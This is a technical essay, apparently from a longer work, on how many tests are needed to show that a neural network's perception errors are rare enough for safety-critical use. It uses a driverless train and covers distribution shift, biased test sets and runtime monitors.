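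Waymo's cars have already driven far enough to measure their rate of crashes with injuries. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 such crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's rate amounts to about 180 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate within roughly 15 percent. The gap between the two rates is too large to be due to chance.

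The comparison could still be biased. Waymo did the calculation itself and, according to Clubic, adjusted the human injury figures by 32 percent to allow for unreported crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the comparison excludes motorways, covers places with hardly any snow and cannot fully account for differences such as the time of day. But a study of about 50 million driverless miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo crashed much less often than people did. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. However, Clubic reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

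Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Tucson.com describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo's crash statistics include collisions regardless of fault. If this death counts, the distance needed to show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles, assuming no other deaths.

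Waymo's cars also drove these miles over several years while the software changed, and mostly after the service had opened to the public. The miles are good evidence about the fleet's record, but they aren't a test of the latest version of the software.

Whole-car statistics also do not isolate the network that interprets the camera images. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated what a direct test of perception would require in Germany. They started from 250 million kilometres of human driving per fatal accident and one labelled image every ten metres, or 25 billion images. The zero-failure rule triples this number. Requiring machines to be ten times safer than people multiplies it by ten, and allotting half of the remaining risk to perception errors doubles it, for a total of 1.5 trillion images. At the lowest labelling cost they considered, about 0.78 euros per image, labelling them all would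 cost more than a trillion euros. This was their most favourable case, and they call the safety factor and the share for perception ad hoc assumptions.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Developers can get by with fewer tests if they have other reasons to trust the network. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to include those reasons without describing every prior belief in detail. An assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value *ε*. Among all beliefs that fit this statement, the method then picks the one that makes the test results least convincing. After *n* tests without failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a limit *p* is at least

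$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the train's assessor wants 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most one in ten million, and already has some confidence that it is at most one in a hundred million. If that prior confidence is 90 percent, the assessor needs 8.3 million tests without an error, compared with 30 million under the zero-failure rule. At 94 percent, 2.1 million are enough. At 50 percent, the method requires 33 million, so the prior confidence does not reduce the number of tests.

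Most of the final confidence must therefore come from evidence other than the test. For ordinary software, assessors might cite a simple design and a long record of similar products. Zhao and colleagues consider such prior knowledge quite hard to obtain for deep learning. An earlier version of the train's network made one error in a thousand, which is a poor basis for 90 percent confidence in a rate 100,000 times lower.

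### Dividing the images into cells

Zhao and colleagues try to supply the missing evidence by testing around known images. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the network is wrong within each one, and weight the results by the operational profile:

$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here *λ*ᵢ is the probability of misclassification inside cell *i*, and Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. The cells must be small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label. The label of a single image then also applies to many slightly altered copies, which a program can generate and test without further human work.

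In a demonstration with points on a square, the researchers used 62,500 cells. The network got 1.8 percent of the ordinary test points wrong, while the cell method estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49 percent, with an upper confidence limit only slightly higher. The narrow range depends on six assumptions, including that the available data represent the operational profile, that the estimates for different cells are independent, and that inputs are evenly spread within a cell.

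The method is weakest in cells without labelled data, where it takes the network's own most frequent answer as the correct one. If a network called every unfamiliar kind of obstacle "clear", the errors that matter most would therefore be counted as correct. Zhao and colleagues recognise that this is a strong assumption and suggest sending such regions to human labellers, if someone can find them.

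Photographs have too many possible cells to test them all. For MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the researchers first compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers. They then examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. The estimated misclassification probabilities were 3.7 and 23.4 percent, compared with ordinary test errors of 2.4 and 8.5 percent. The estimates were higher because small changes to an image easily misled these networks. The researchers omitted the variances for both collections, so the estimates have no upper confidence limits. Dong and colleagues later extended the method and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. No one has yet used it to demonstrate a rate near one in ten million.

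In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues at the University of Bremen study obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. They analyse the network's layers mathematically to sort possible images into equivalence classes based on how the network processes them, then use statistical tests to estimate the remaining error probability and an upper confidence limit. They argue that a test can cover a trained network comprehensively only if it takes the network's internal structure into account. They use the resulting error probability to calculate the hazard rate for a train with three redundant channels.

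Sorting images into classes can reveal parts of the network that a random test missed, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely classes and the network passes 30 random tests in each. Those 30,000 tests support an upper limit of about one error in 10,000 images, the same as without classes. Fewer tests are enough only if the developers can show that the network behaves the same way throughout each class. If one correct answer guaranteed all the others in its class, 1,000 tests would be enough.

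Splitting the task between two networks could also reduce the number of test images needed. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that 52 million images would be enough, instead of the 1.5 trillion, if the system failed only when both networks did and the two networks' errors were independent. In their experiments, however, the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.6.

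### What a proof about a small region adds

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check every input in a region, while testing checks only a sample. A typical proof starts from one correctly classified image and shows that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a given amount. Even if each pixel of a 28-by-28 image of a digit can go up or down by only one brightness level, there are up to 10³⁷⁴ possible images, too many to test.

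A robustness proof can rule out a specific weakness, such as a "stop" signal changing to "proceed" because of slight sensor noise, but it doesn't show that the network is usually right. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture. It is perfectly robust, because no change to the image alters its answer, but it is useless. A robustness proof is relevant to reliability only if the answer it shows to be stable is also correct.

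The region is also tiny, containing only one in 10¹⁵¹⁴ of the about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible digit images of that size. Most of the images outside it are meaningless noise, but the next real photograph will almost certainly fall outside it too. For example, a tree seen from two metres further along the track differs from the stored image by much more than one brightness level per pixel.

To turn proofs into a failure rate, assessors need to know how often real inputs fall inside the verified regions. If the network is provably correct on a share *v* of the operational profile, its misclassification rate is at most 1 − *v*. A limit of one in ten million would require proofs covering 99.99999 percent of what the camera will see. Zhao and colleagues describe how an assessor using their cell model could count the verified part of each cell as correct and assume the worst about the rest. The assessor would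 still have to estimate each cell's weight from data.

Most verification methods also give only a yes or no answer, as Dong and colleagues point out, and they struggle with large networks and large images. The answer is no whether the network misclassifies one image among billions in a region or half of them. Probabilistic robustness instead measures the share of inputs in a region that the network classifies correctly, but it depends on an assumed distribution of those inputs and usually relies on sampling.

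Even a complete proof would apply only to a mathematical description of the network and its inputs. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that proofs about ordinary programs can contain mistakes or rest on a description that doesn't match the real world. For the train, a proof about pixel values cannot rule out failures caused by a muddy lens unless someone has described mathematically how mud changes an image.

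## Why images in operation differ from test images

The sample sizes calculated so far are valid only if the test images and the images in operation come from the same source. Researchers call a change in that source a distribution shift. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those from the source of the training data.

### Fog, sofas and crowded yards

In fog, a fallen tree loses its outline and its colours turn grey. A replacement camera with a different lens alters every image. In both cases, the images look different but the correct answers stay the same. This is called covariate shift. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text together, describes it as a change in the distribution of images with the same set of labels.

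Images in operation can also show kinds of objects that were missing from the training and test images. A network trained to recognise only cars, lorries and pedestrians has no correct class for a horse, but softmax still divides 100 percent among those three classes. The train's network should classify any object on the track as "obstacle", but if its training examples of obstacles were trees, cars and people, it may classify a sofa as "clear". Some runtime monitors are designed to detect such unfamiliar inputs.

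Class frequencies can also change while each class looks the same, as they do between the open line and the depot yard. Developers can correct for this by calculation if they know the new frequencies.

Deliberate attacks are a separate case because an attacker searches for small changes to an image that make the network fail, and can change tactics when the developers respond. Lohn points out that snow does not adapt to defeat a classifier, and that nobody calls cars brittle just because an enthusiast can drain the brake fluid.

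The way people collect pictures adds further differences, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* lists many of them. Photographers go out in sunshine, and developers take the top results of an image search because they are easy to get. People who know they are being photographed may pose. Volunteers send pictures from where they live. None of this involves wrong labels, so checking the labels will not reveal it.

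### New test sets made to the old recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to avoid any shift. They collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the same sources as the originals, with the same labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they used only photographs uploaded to Flickr, an image-sharing site, in a similar period to the originals. They then tested a decade's worth of classifiers on the new images.

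Every classifier did worse, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, which means its misclassification rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent. If the share of obstacles that the train's network misses grew by the same factor, it would make about 1.5 dangerous errors an hour on the open line instead of 0.54.

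The drops were too large to be chance, since a sample of 10,000 images puts the accuracy within about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, though they could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount. Overfitting to the old test sets was a more plausible explanation than chance, because developers had tuned their networks on the same images for years, but it should have made newer networks gain less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

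They then showed how much the choice of images matters. At least ten paid annotators had looked at each candidate picture and marked whether it showed the class in question. From the same pool, the researchers assembled three ImageNet test sets with different rules and removed incorrect images by hand:

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of annotators who accepted the image | Change in average top-1 accuracy from the original set |
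|---|---|---|
| Match the acceptance rates of the original images | 73 percent | −11.8 points |
| At least 70 percent acceptance | 85 percent | −3.2 points |
| Highest acceptance in each class | 93 percent | +2.1 points |

Average accuracy varied by about 14 percentage points between sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same website. A developer who drops confusing pictures from a test set without disclosing it can raise measured accuracy by more than several years of research would.

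*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later identified a mistake in the first row of the table. Ten annotators give only a noisy measurement of how easy an image is. The original ImageNet images had already passed a filter, while the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many poor images. A new image that seven of ten annotators accepted was therefore more likely than an original with the same score to be a poor image that had scored well by luck, so matching the scores let in harder images. When 40 annotators looked at each image, they accepted the original ones 85.2 percent of the time and the new ones 80.7 percent. Correcting for this difference left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

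This weakens the claim that classifiers fail on new images of the same difficulty. A safety assessor still has reason for concern, because the networks did get those images wrong, and a selection flaw that careful researchers had overlooked shifted accuracy by about eight points.

### Blur, darkness and newer networks

Lohn tested how quickly accuracy falls as image quality declines. He degraded 1,000 random ImageNet images in ten ways, each at ten strengths. He used three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch covering part of the image, and many small patches with about the same total area. The strongest darkening lowered the brightness by 220 on a scale of 255, and the largest single patch measured 150 pixels on each side. He then ran five standard networks on the degraded images without retraining the networks.

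Accuracy usually fell gradually as images became less like those used in training. With increasing Gaussian blur, which smears each pixel over its neighbours, accuracy dropped roughly linearly and then levelled off far above random guessing. All five networks were less accurate on images with many small patches, which resemble falling snow, than on images with one large patch. The related networks VGG-16 and VGG-19 were comparatively stable when brightness changed, while Inception and Xception were comparatively stable against noise. Inception did poorly on darkened and brightened images.

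Lohn concludes that neural networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests. That is fair for the accuracies he measured, but a gradual decline can still invalidate a safety claim. If the accuracy of the train's network slipped from 99.9 to 99 percent in drizzle, the accuracy curve would look almost flat, but the network would make ten times as many errors. In a test with 1,000 images, the expected number of errors would rise from only one to ten. Lohn also applied one kind of damage at a time, whereas darkness, rain and a dirty lens can occur together on a November evening.

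He suggests that certifiers grade operating conditions by their distance from the training data, estimate how often each grade occurs, and set a required performance for each. For the train, suppose that 5 percent of obstacles appear in fog and the network misses 3 percent of those, compared with 0.15 percent in clear weather. The average miss rate is then 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.0015, or about 0.29 percent, nearly double the clear-weather rate.

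Newer networks handle many of these degradations better, partly because they have seen them in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the huge image collections developers now gather from the web already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so most of the distortions in ImageNet-C, an older robustness benchmark, are not OOD for a network trained on such a collection. They designed new distortions, which still caused considerable trouble for the leading models of the time, including Gemini and GPT-4o. They also tested people on the same distortions in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best people. In earlier experiments that Lohn cites, people had outperformed machines on most kinds of manipulated image.

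A good score on ordinary test images does not always mean good performance under shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applies changes such as a cartoon or painting style at increasing strengths. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scans an image with small filters, while DeiT3, a transformer, relates all parts of an image to one another. ConvNeXt was more accurate on ordinary images, but DeiT3 held up better under shift. The gaps between networks also depended on the type of change, and they widened as the cartoon style grew stronger. Recht and colleagues found a stable ranking of networks on near-copies of the old test sets, but such a ranking may not hold under larger changes. Developers who choose between two networks for the train should compare them on images with fog and glare as well as on the usual test images.

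Models that combine vision and language also have this problem. All the models tested scored significantly lower on the OOD-H part of *OODBench* than on familiar images, and models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. *OODBench* used a scoring model to select shifted images, so the size of the drop partly reflects that selection. The drop also does not show how often a camera on a particular railway would encounter such images.

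### Can a biased test set limit the true error rate?

Each of these experiments measures how much accuracy falls under one particular change. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos argue more generally that a test set not drawn at random, however large, provides no useful bound on a network's true accuracy.

They define true accuracy as the average over all *N* images that the network could ever meet. A test uses *n* of them. The expected squared difference between the measured and the true accuracy is

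$$\mathrm{MSE} = E[\rho^2]\times\frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\times\sigma^2$$

Here *σ*² is the variance of the network's success from image to image, which equals *p*(1 − *p*) for a true accuracy of *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation, across all *N* images, between an image's presence in the test set and the network's success on it. If developers tend to pick easy images, *ρ* is positive and the test overstates the accuracy. *E* is the average over the test sets that the same selection process could produce.

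In a random sample, *ρ*² averages 1/(*N* − 1). The *N* − 1 in the formula then cancels, and for a large population the expected squared error is about *σ*²/*n*, so a random sample of 20,000 images is equally informative whether there are a million possible images or 10²⁰. With any other kind of selection, this cancellation isn't guaranteed, and a tiny correlation can outweigh the benefit of an enormous sample.

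Meng (2018) derived the relationship for surveys in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it in a large election study. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

Vaccination surveys provide further examples. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey in India with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 percent on average, while one with 2,700 was off by 14 percent. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applied the formula to American surveys, one of which collected about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook. An early version of the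 paper equated that survey's weekly sample with a random sample of 20 people.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped to run the Facebook survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that such a figure applies only to estimating a population average. They had designed the survey to track changes and compare places, which works if the bias stays roughly constant. Even on a day when the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate unusually poorly, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well.

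The same defence works for some uses of image test sets. Recht and colleagues found large drops in accuracy but almost the same ranking of networks, so the old ImageNet images were still useful for choosing between similar designs. But a safety claim needs the error rate itself, and Reinhart and Tibshirani's objection does not help with that.

### Where the argument holds and where it goes too far

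Goldman and Tsotsos are right that bias does not shrink as a test set grows. Suppose the train's network misses 0.1 percent of obstacles by day and 1 percent at night, and half of all obstacles appear at night. Its overall miss rate is then 0.55 percent. If the developers photograph only by day, a test on 10,000 obstacles will give an estimate near 0.1 percent. A test on ten million will narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate will still be near 0.1 percent instead of 0.55.

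Nobody can measure a test set's bias from the test set alone, because selection cannot be correlated with success using only selected images. Estimating this correlation, *ρ*, requires either the true accuracy, which would make the estimate unnecessary, or outside knowledge of how people chose the images.

Their best-known calculation is less convincing. They take a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists consider small, and set *σ*² to 1/4, its largest possible value. Testing half of all possible images then leaves a typical error of up to five percentage points, about the same as testing a random sample of 100 images would. They conclude that being confident of the accuracy to within five points requires testing at least half of all images, or 5 × 10¹⁹ if there are 10²⁰.

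This reasoning keeps the correlation at 0.1 for every sample size, but when a sample is a tiny fraction of the population, being in it cannot correlate that strongly with anything. If the train's developers test 20,000 out of 10²⁰ images, nearly every image is outside the test set. For a network with 50 percent accuracy, Meng gives the maximum correlation as the square root of *n*/(*N* − *n*), here about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Using 0.1 in the formula anyway gives a typical error of 3.5 million, which is impossible because accuracy must lie between 0 and 1. Meng warns researchers to check that their chosen values don't produce such impossible results.

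Goldman and Tsotsos quote the same limit to show that the worst possible error does not depend on *n*. This is true, but the worst case is one in which someone deliberately picks only images that the network gets right. For accuracy on the 20,000 images to be within five percentage points of the true accuracy, the correlation would have to stay below about a tenth of its limit. Careful developers may well achieve that without collecting half of all possible images.

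The value *σ*² = 1/4 applies to a network that is right half the time. At a true accuracy of 99.9 percent, *σ*² is about 0.001, which is 250 times smaller. The correlation then cannot exceed about 0.03 even when the test covers half of all images, so a correlation of 0.1 is impossible. The most biased half would contain all of the errors or none, so the measured error rate would be 0.2 percent or zero instead of 0.1 percent.

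A test that can find no errors when the true error rate is one in a thousand cannot support a claim of one in ten million. Using the smaller variance also assumes the accuracy that the developers are trying to show. They know that the network scored 99.9 percent on their images, but its accuracy may be only 95 percent on the railway. Goldman and Tsotsos follow normal statistical practice in using the maximum variance when the accuracy is unknown.

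The error rate in operation can exceed the measured rate by almost as much as the share of operation that the test set leaves out. If 1 percent of images in operation show snow on the track and the test set contains none of these, the overall error rate could be almost one percentage point higher than measured, even if the test set represents all other conditions perfectly. As with formal proofs, a limit of one error in ten million leaves almost no room for untested conditions, unless the developers have other evidence about how the network behaves in them.

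Weighting the test images, as in importance sampling, can correct part of the bias. To correct for too few rainy test images, developers need to know what share of images in operation show rain, and the rainy test images must be a fair sample of those. Weighting cannot correct for a condition that appears in no test image. Some collections, such as the driving videos of BDD100K, deliberately include several places and many kinds of weather, which reduces such gaps. But Goldman and Tsotsos argue that nobody can list every feature that affects whether a picture is included in a collection.

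### Recording in the place of use

Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples are possible in some settings. For example, a hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, that collection can serve as a random sample of the X-rays a classifier will process there. Applying the test result to other hospitals in the area also requires assuming that their X-rays follow the same distribution, and each broader claim requires another assumption that could be wrong.

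The train's developers could similarly mount the final camera on trains that already run on the line, record every journey, and choose test images or whole approaches at random from the recordings. Nobody would then decide which weather or which bends in the track to photograph. The remaining difference between test images and images in operation would come from conditions that change after the recording period.

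*Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) extends this approach by using inputs that a network receives after release. People label a sample of these inputs, which is accurate but expensive, and an automatic check estimates more cheaply whether the network's other answers are correct. The results can also guide retraining.

Recording can provide enough data for a modest target. With 7.2 obstacles an hour and the radar as a second safeguard, the 21,600 approaches needed for the SIL 1 limit would take 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous running. But recordings made from April to July would contain no snow and few dark evenings. A hundred trains could record the 300,000 hours needed for the SIL 3 limit in the same four months, and their images would still include no winter conditions.

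The recordings stop being representative when the conditions change. A new camera, a night timetable or an extension through a tunnel would each require new recordings. Building work beside the track could also require them, and the railway's software department might not hear about it. Even a full year of recordings includes only one winter and will probably miss a flood that comes once in twenty years.

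Obstacles are also rare. On a well-fenced line, the cameras might record 3,000 hours without filming one, and those recordings would provide no evidence that the network can recognise a person on the line. The developers would have to stage obstacles and choose the objects, positions and weather. A volunteer standing between the rails at noon looks very different from someone who has fallen there at night.

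## What a runtime monitor does and how much it can reduce risk

The developers of the driverless train cannot film every obstacle in advance, but they can add a runtime monitor, a program that checks during the journey whether the train should rely on each of the network's outputs. If the network outputs "clear" but the monitor raises an alarm, the train can slow down before anyone knows whether there is a tree on the track.

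### The argument for checking in operation

The argument for a runtime monitor has four premises: some errors remain after training, testing cannot show that they are rare enough, conditions change after the test, and an error caught in time does not have to cause harm.

Few people dispute the empirical claim that some errors remain. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues hold that classifiers will always be prone to misclassification, however hard their developers try. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) say that conventional safety software, which engineers write to a specification, may be free of faults. They consider this unlikely for a neural network because its failures are too easy to find. Developers can reduce the error that comes from imperfect training and from the network's design. Some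 error remains whatever the training, because people label some images differently. If half the labellers call a grey shape on the ballast a branch and the other half call it a shadow, no answer will match them all.

The premise about testing rests partly on arithmetic and partly on a practical judgement about how many images developers can collect. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) argues that tests cannot cover every rare case and that retraining a deployed network for each new kind of failure is impractical, and it presents monitors as an addition to testing. The strength of the premise depends on the target. Given enough time, a railway could record the 21,600 approaches that the SIL 1 limit requires, so developers with that target might not need a monitor on these grounds.

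Recht and colleagues, among others, measured drops in accuracy that are part of the evidence that conditions change. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a stop-sign recogniser built for German roads. A car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign the sign. Tests before release can't include a sign that doesn't exist yet, but a monitor will at least receive the first image of it.

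Whether catching an error prevents harm depends on the machine. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) therefore judges measures taken during operation by whether they stop the remaining errors from violating a safety goal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that detecting an error is useless if the response comes too late to intervene safely. If the train can stop in time only by reacting to one of the first three images of an obstacle, the monitor has about three tenths of a second to raise an alarm, and even a correct alarm on the tenth image would be too late.

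These premises are a reason to build a monitor, but they don't show how many errors it catches or that it reduces the risk enough.

### From an image to an alarm

A monitor can calculate a score from the camera image, the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute), or the final output. A simple monitor might compare an image's brightness with that of the training images. Another might record the range of each activation during training and count how many activations fall outside their range on a new image. A third might use the highest softmax value in the output and treat a low value as a warning.

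Developers usually fit the monitor to the training images alone, because they have no representative collection of unsafe ones. But the network gets some of those training images wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that removing these images before fitting produced better monitors.

The monitor must calculate its score without the correct label. Traditional safety monitors often have an easier task because they can check a rule directly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes a factory robot whose monitor compares the robot's braking distance with a laser measurement of the distance to the nearest obstacle. No comparable rule determines whether pixels show a fallen tree, and a program that always gave the right answer could replace the network.

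The score is therefore only indirect evidence of an error. The same is true of softmax values. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) warns that they cannot guarantee that a monitor will predict failures.

To turn the score into a decision, developers choose a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate (the share of the network's errors that the monitor lets through) but raises the false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects). Developers can measure the false alarm rate on ordinary images and set the threshold to keep it at, say, 1 percent. At 36,000 images an hour, that means about 360 false alarms an hour. If every alarm stopped the train, limiting unnecessary stops to one a day would require a false alarm rate of about one in 864,000, assuming that the alarms are isolated.

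An alarm also needs a response. Kläs and colleagues list several, including slowing down, asking the driver to take over, and switching to a less capable algorithm that engineers have already shown to be safe. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be dangerous when there is little time to react, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Some machines have no safe state to enter. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying a threshold, a response, a deadline and who has the authority to resolve the alarm for each condition that a monitor checks. It also recommends planning for failures of the monitor itself, such as relying on out-of-date data or raising more alarms than people can handle.

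### Wrong conditions, unfamiliar images and wrong answers

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a monitor can be designed to detect, with the example of a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

Some runtime monitors detect when a system is outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to work. The runway network's ODD includes a cone of permitted approach positions, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side, and a roll limit of 10 degrees. An ODD monitor can check these limits with satellite positioning and motion sensors, without using the image. Because it applies explicit rules, engineers may be able to verify and certify it.

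An OOD monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. In the runway study, it measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and quantity of edges. If any of the four is extreme compared with the training images, the monitor rejects the image.

Monitors of the remaining kind look for out-of-model-scope inputs, on which this particular network fails, whether or not they resemble the training data. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network *f* as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

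$$D_f = \{x \in X \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here *X* is the set of all possible inputs and Ω(*x*) is the correct answer for input *x*. A perfect monitor would accept all inputs in *D*_f and reject all others. Two networks trained on the same images usually have different scopes, so the perfect monitor for one would make mistakes on the other.

The following runway images show how each kind of monitor can miss a problem that falls under another:

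| Image | Problem | Monitor that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a runway from five nautical miles away | Outside the ODD | An OOD monitor, if all four image properties are normal |
| View from inside the cone, with heavy noise from a faulty camera | OOD | An ODD monitor that checks only position and attitude |
| Normal-looking view from inside the cone, where the network marks the wrong area as runway | Out of model scope | Both of the above |

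Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an overturned lorry, which could pass the same two checks. The car may be on a permitted road in good light, and the image may have normal brightness, but the network could still fail to recognise a lorry on its side.

In practice, the categories are harder to separate. The written ODD for the runway network excludes fog, but the ODD monitor had no weather data, so it could not enforce that rule. Dario and colleagues also found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the original training set were inside the approach cone, and they removed the rest before training. Otherwise, many images from outside the ODD would have counted as familiar.

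Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge every monitor by whether it catches wrong answers, because an input's unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to whether the network will get it wrong. They illustrate this with a network that classified 93.7 percent of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent at three increasing levels of brightness. It is unclear at which level the images become out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at the first of these levels would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. If it accepted all the original images, it would miss the network's errors on 6.3 percent of them.

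*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines "out of model scope" differently from Guérin and colleagues, who use it for inputs that the network gets wrong. The paper calls an input out of model scope if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its predictions rely. A program can check for this during a flight, whereas establishing that an answer is wrong requires the correct label. Missing features may predict an error, but developers still have to test how often they do.

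### How many errors remain

An alarm doesn't come with a failure rate. As *CUBICS* (2026) observes, runtime monitors typically report that a system has or has not violated a constraint, without quantifying confidence in its probability of failure. To calculate the remaining error rate *r*, developers multiply the misclassification rate *m* by the miss rate *q*:

$$r = m \times q$$

If the train's network gets one image in a thousand wrong and the monitor misses 10 percent of those errors, one wrong answer gets through per 10,000 images. To reduce that rate to one in ten million, the monitor must miss no more than one error in 10,000.

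The miss rate alone is a poor measure of a monitor's usefulness. A program that rejects half of all answers at random has a miss rate of 50 percent and halves the remaining error rate, but the answers it accepts are no more reliable than before. Bensalem and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a monitor that rejects everything makes the network safe but useless.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes three measures. In the simplified form that Dario and colleagues use, safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share on which it misses one, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct answer. On a million images from the train, a monitor with a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent would catch 900 errors, miss 100 and raise 9,990 false alarms.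 Even with this fairly accurate monitor, eleven of every twelve alarms would be false, because the network is so rarely wrong.

A safety calculation also needs the monitor's miss rate for dangerous errors alone. On the open line, the train's network wrongly reports an obstacle on 17.8 images an hour and misses an obstacle on 0.54. A monitor that caught all the false reports and none of the missed obstacles would miss only about 3 percent of all errors, but it would prevent no collisions.

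A monitor's miss rate can change when developers improve the network. Suppose a network makes 1,000 errors in a million images and its monitor catches 900. Retraining then removes 800 errors, all of which the monitor would have caught. The monitor still misses 100 errors, so the system is no safer, but the miss rate has risen from 10 to 50 percent because the network now makes only 200 errors. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, saw a similar effect in simulated driving, where improving the learned controller could make a separate safety monitor less effective. Some additional training made the controller's own behaviour safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe.

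The formula also assumes that *m* and *q* hold in the conditions of use. Kläs and colleagues add a term for images from outside the intended conditions and assume, as a worst case, that the network fails on all of them. If one image in 2,000 came from outside those conditions and the developers could claim nothing about the monitor's performance on such images, the remaining error rate could be one in 2,000, even if the monitor caught every error on the other images.

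They see no sound way to measure how well advanced detectors catch such images, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. Simple checks can be an exception. In their stop-sign example, they assume that half of the outside cases occur because the car has left Germany and that a satellite position check catches 99 percent of those, so the check catches 49.5 percent of all outside cases.

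### The monitor needs testing too

A miss rate of one in 10,000 is itself a claim that developers have to demonstrate. By the zero-failure rule, they need about 30,000 independent errors of the network, all of which the monitor catches, to have 95 percent confidence in it. If the network errs once in a thousand images, finding 30,000 errors takes about 30 million images. Testing the network and monitor together for a remaining error rate of one in ten million also takes about 30 million images. The two numbers agree for any values of *m* and *q*:

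$$\frac{3/q}{m} = \frac{3}{mq} = \frac{3}{r}$$

The monitor may make the system safer, but it does not make the same level of safety easier to demonstrate with ordinary test images.

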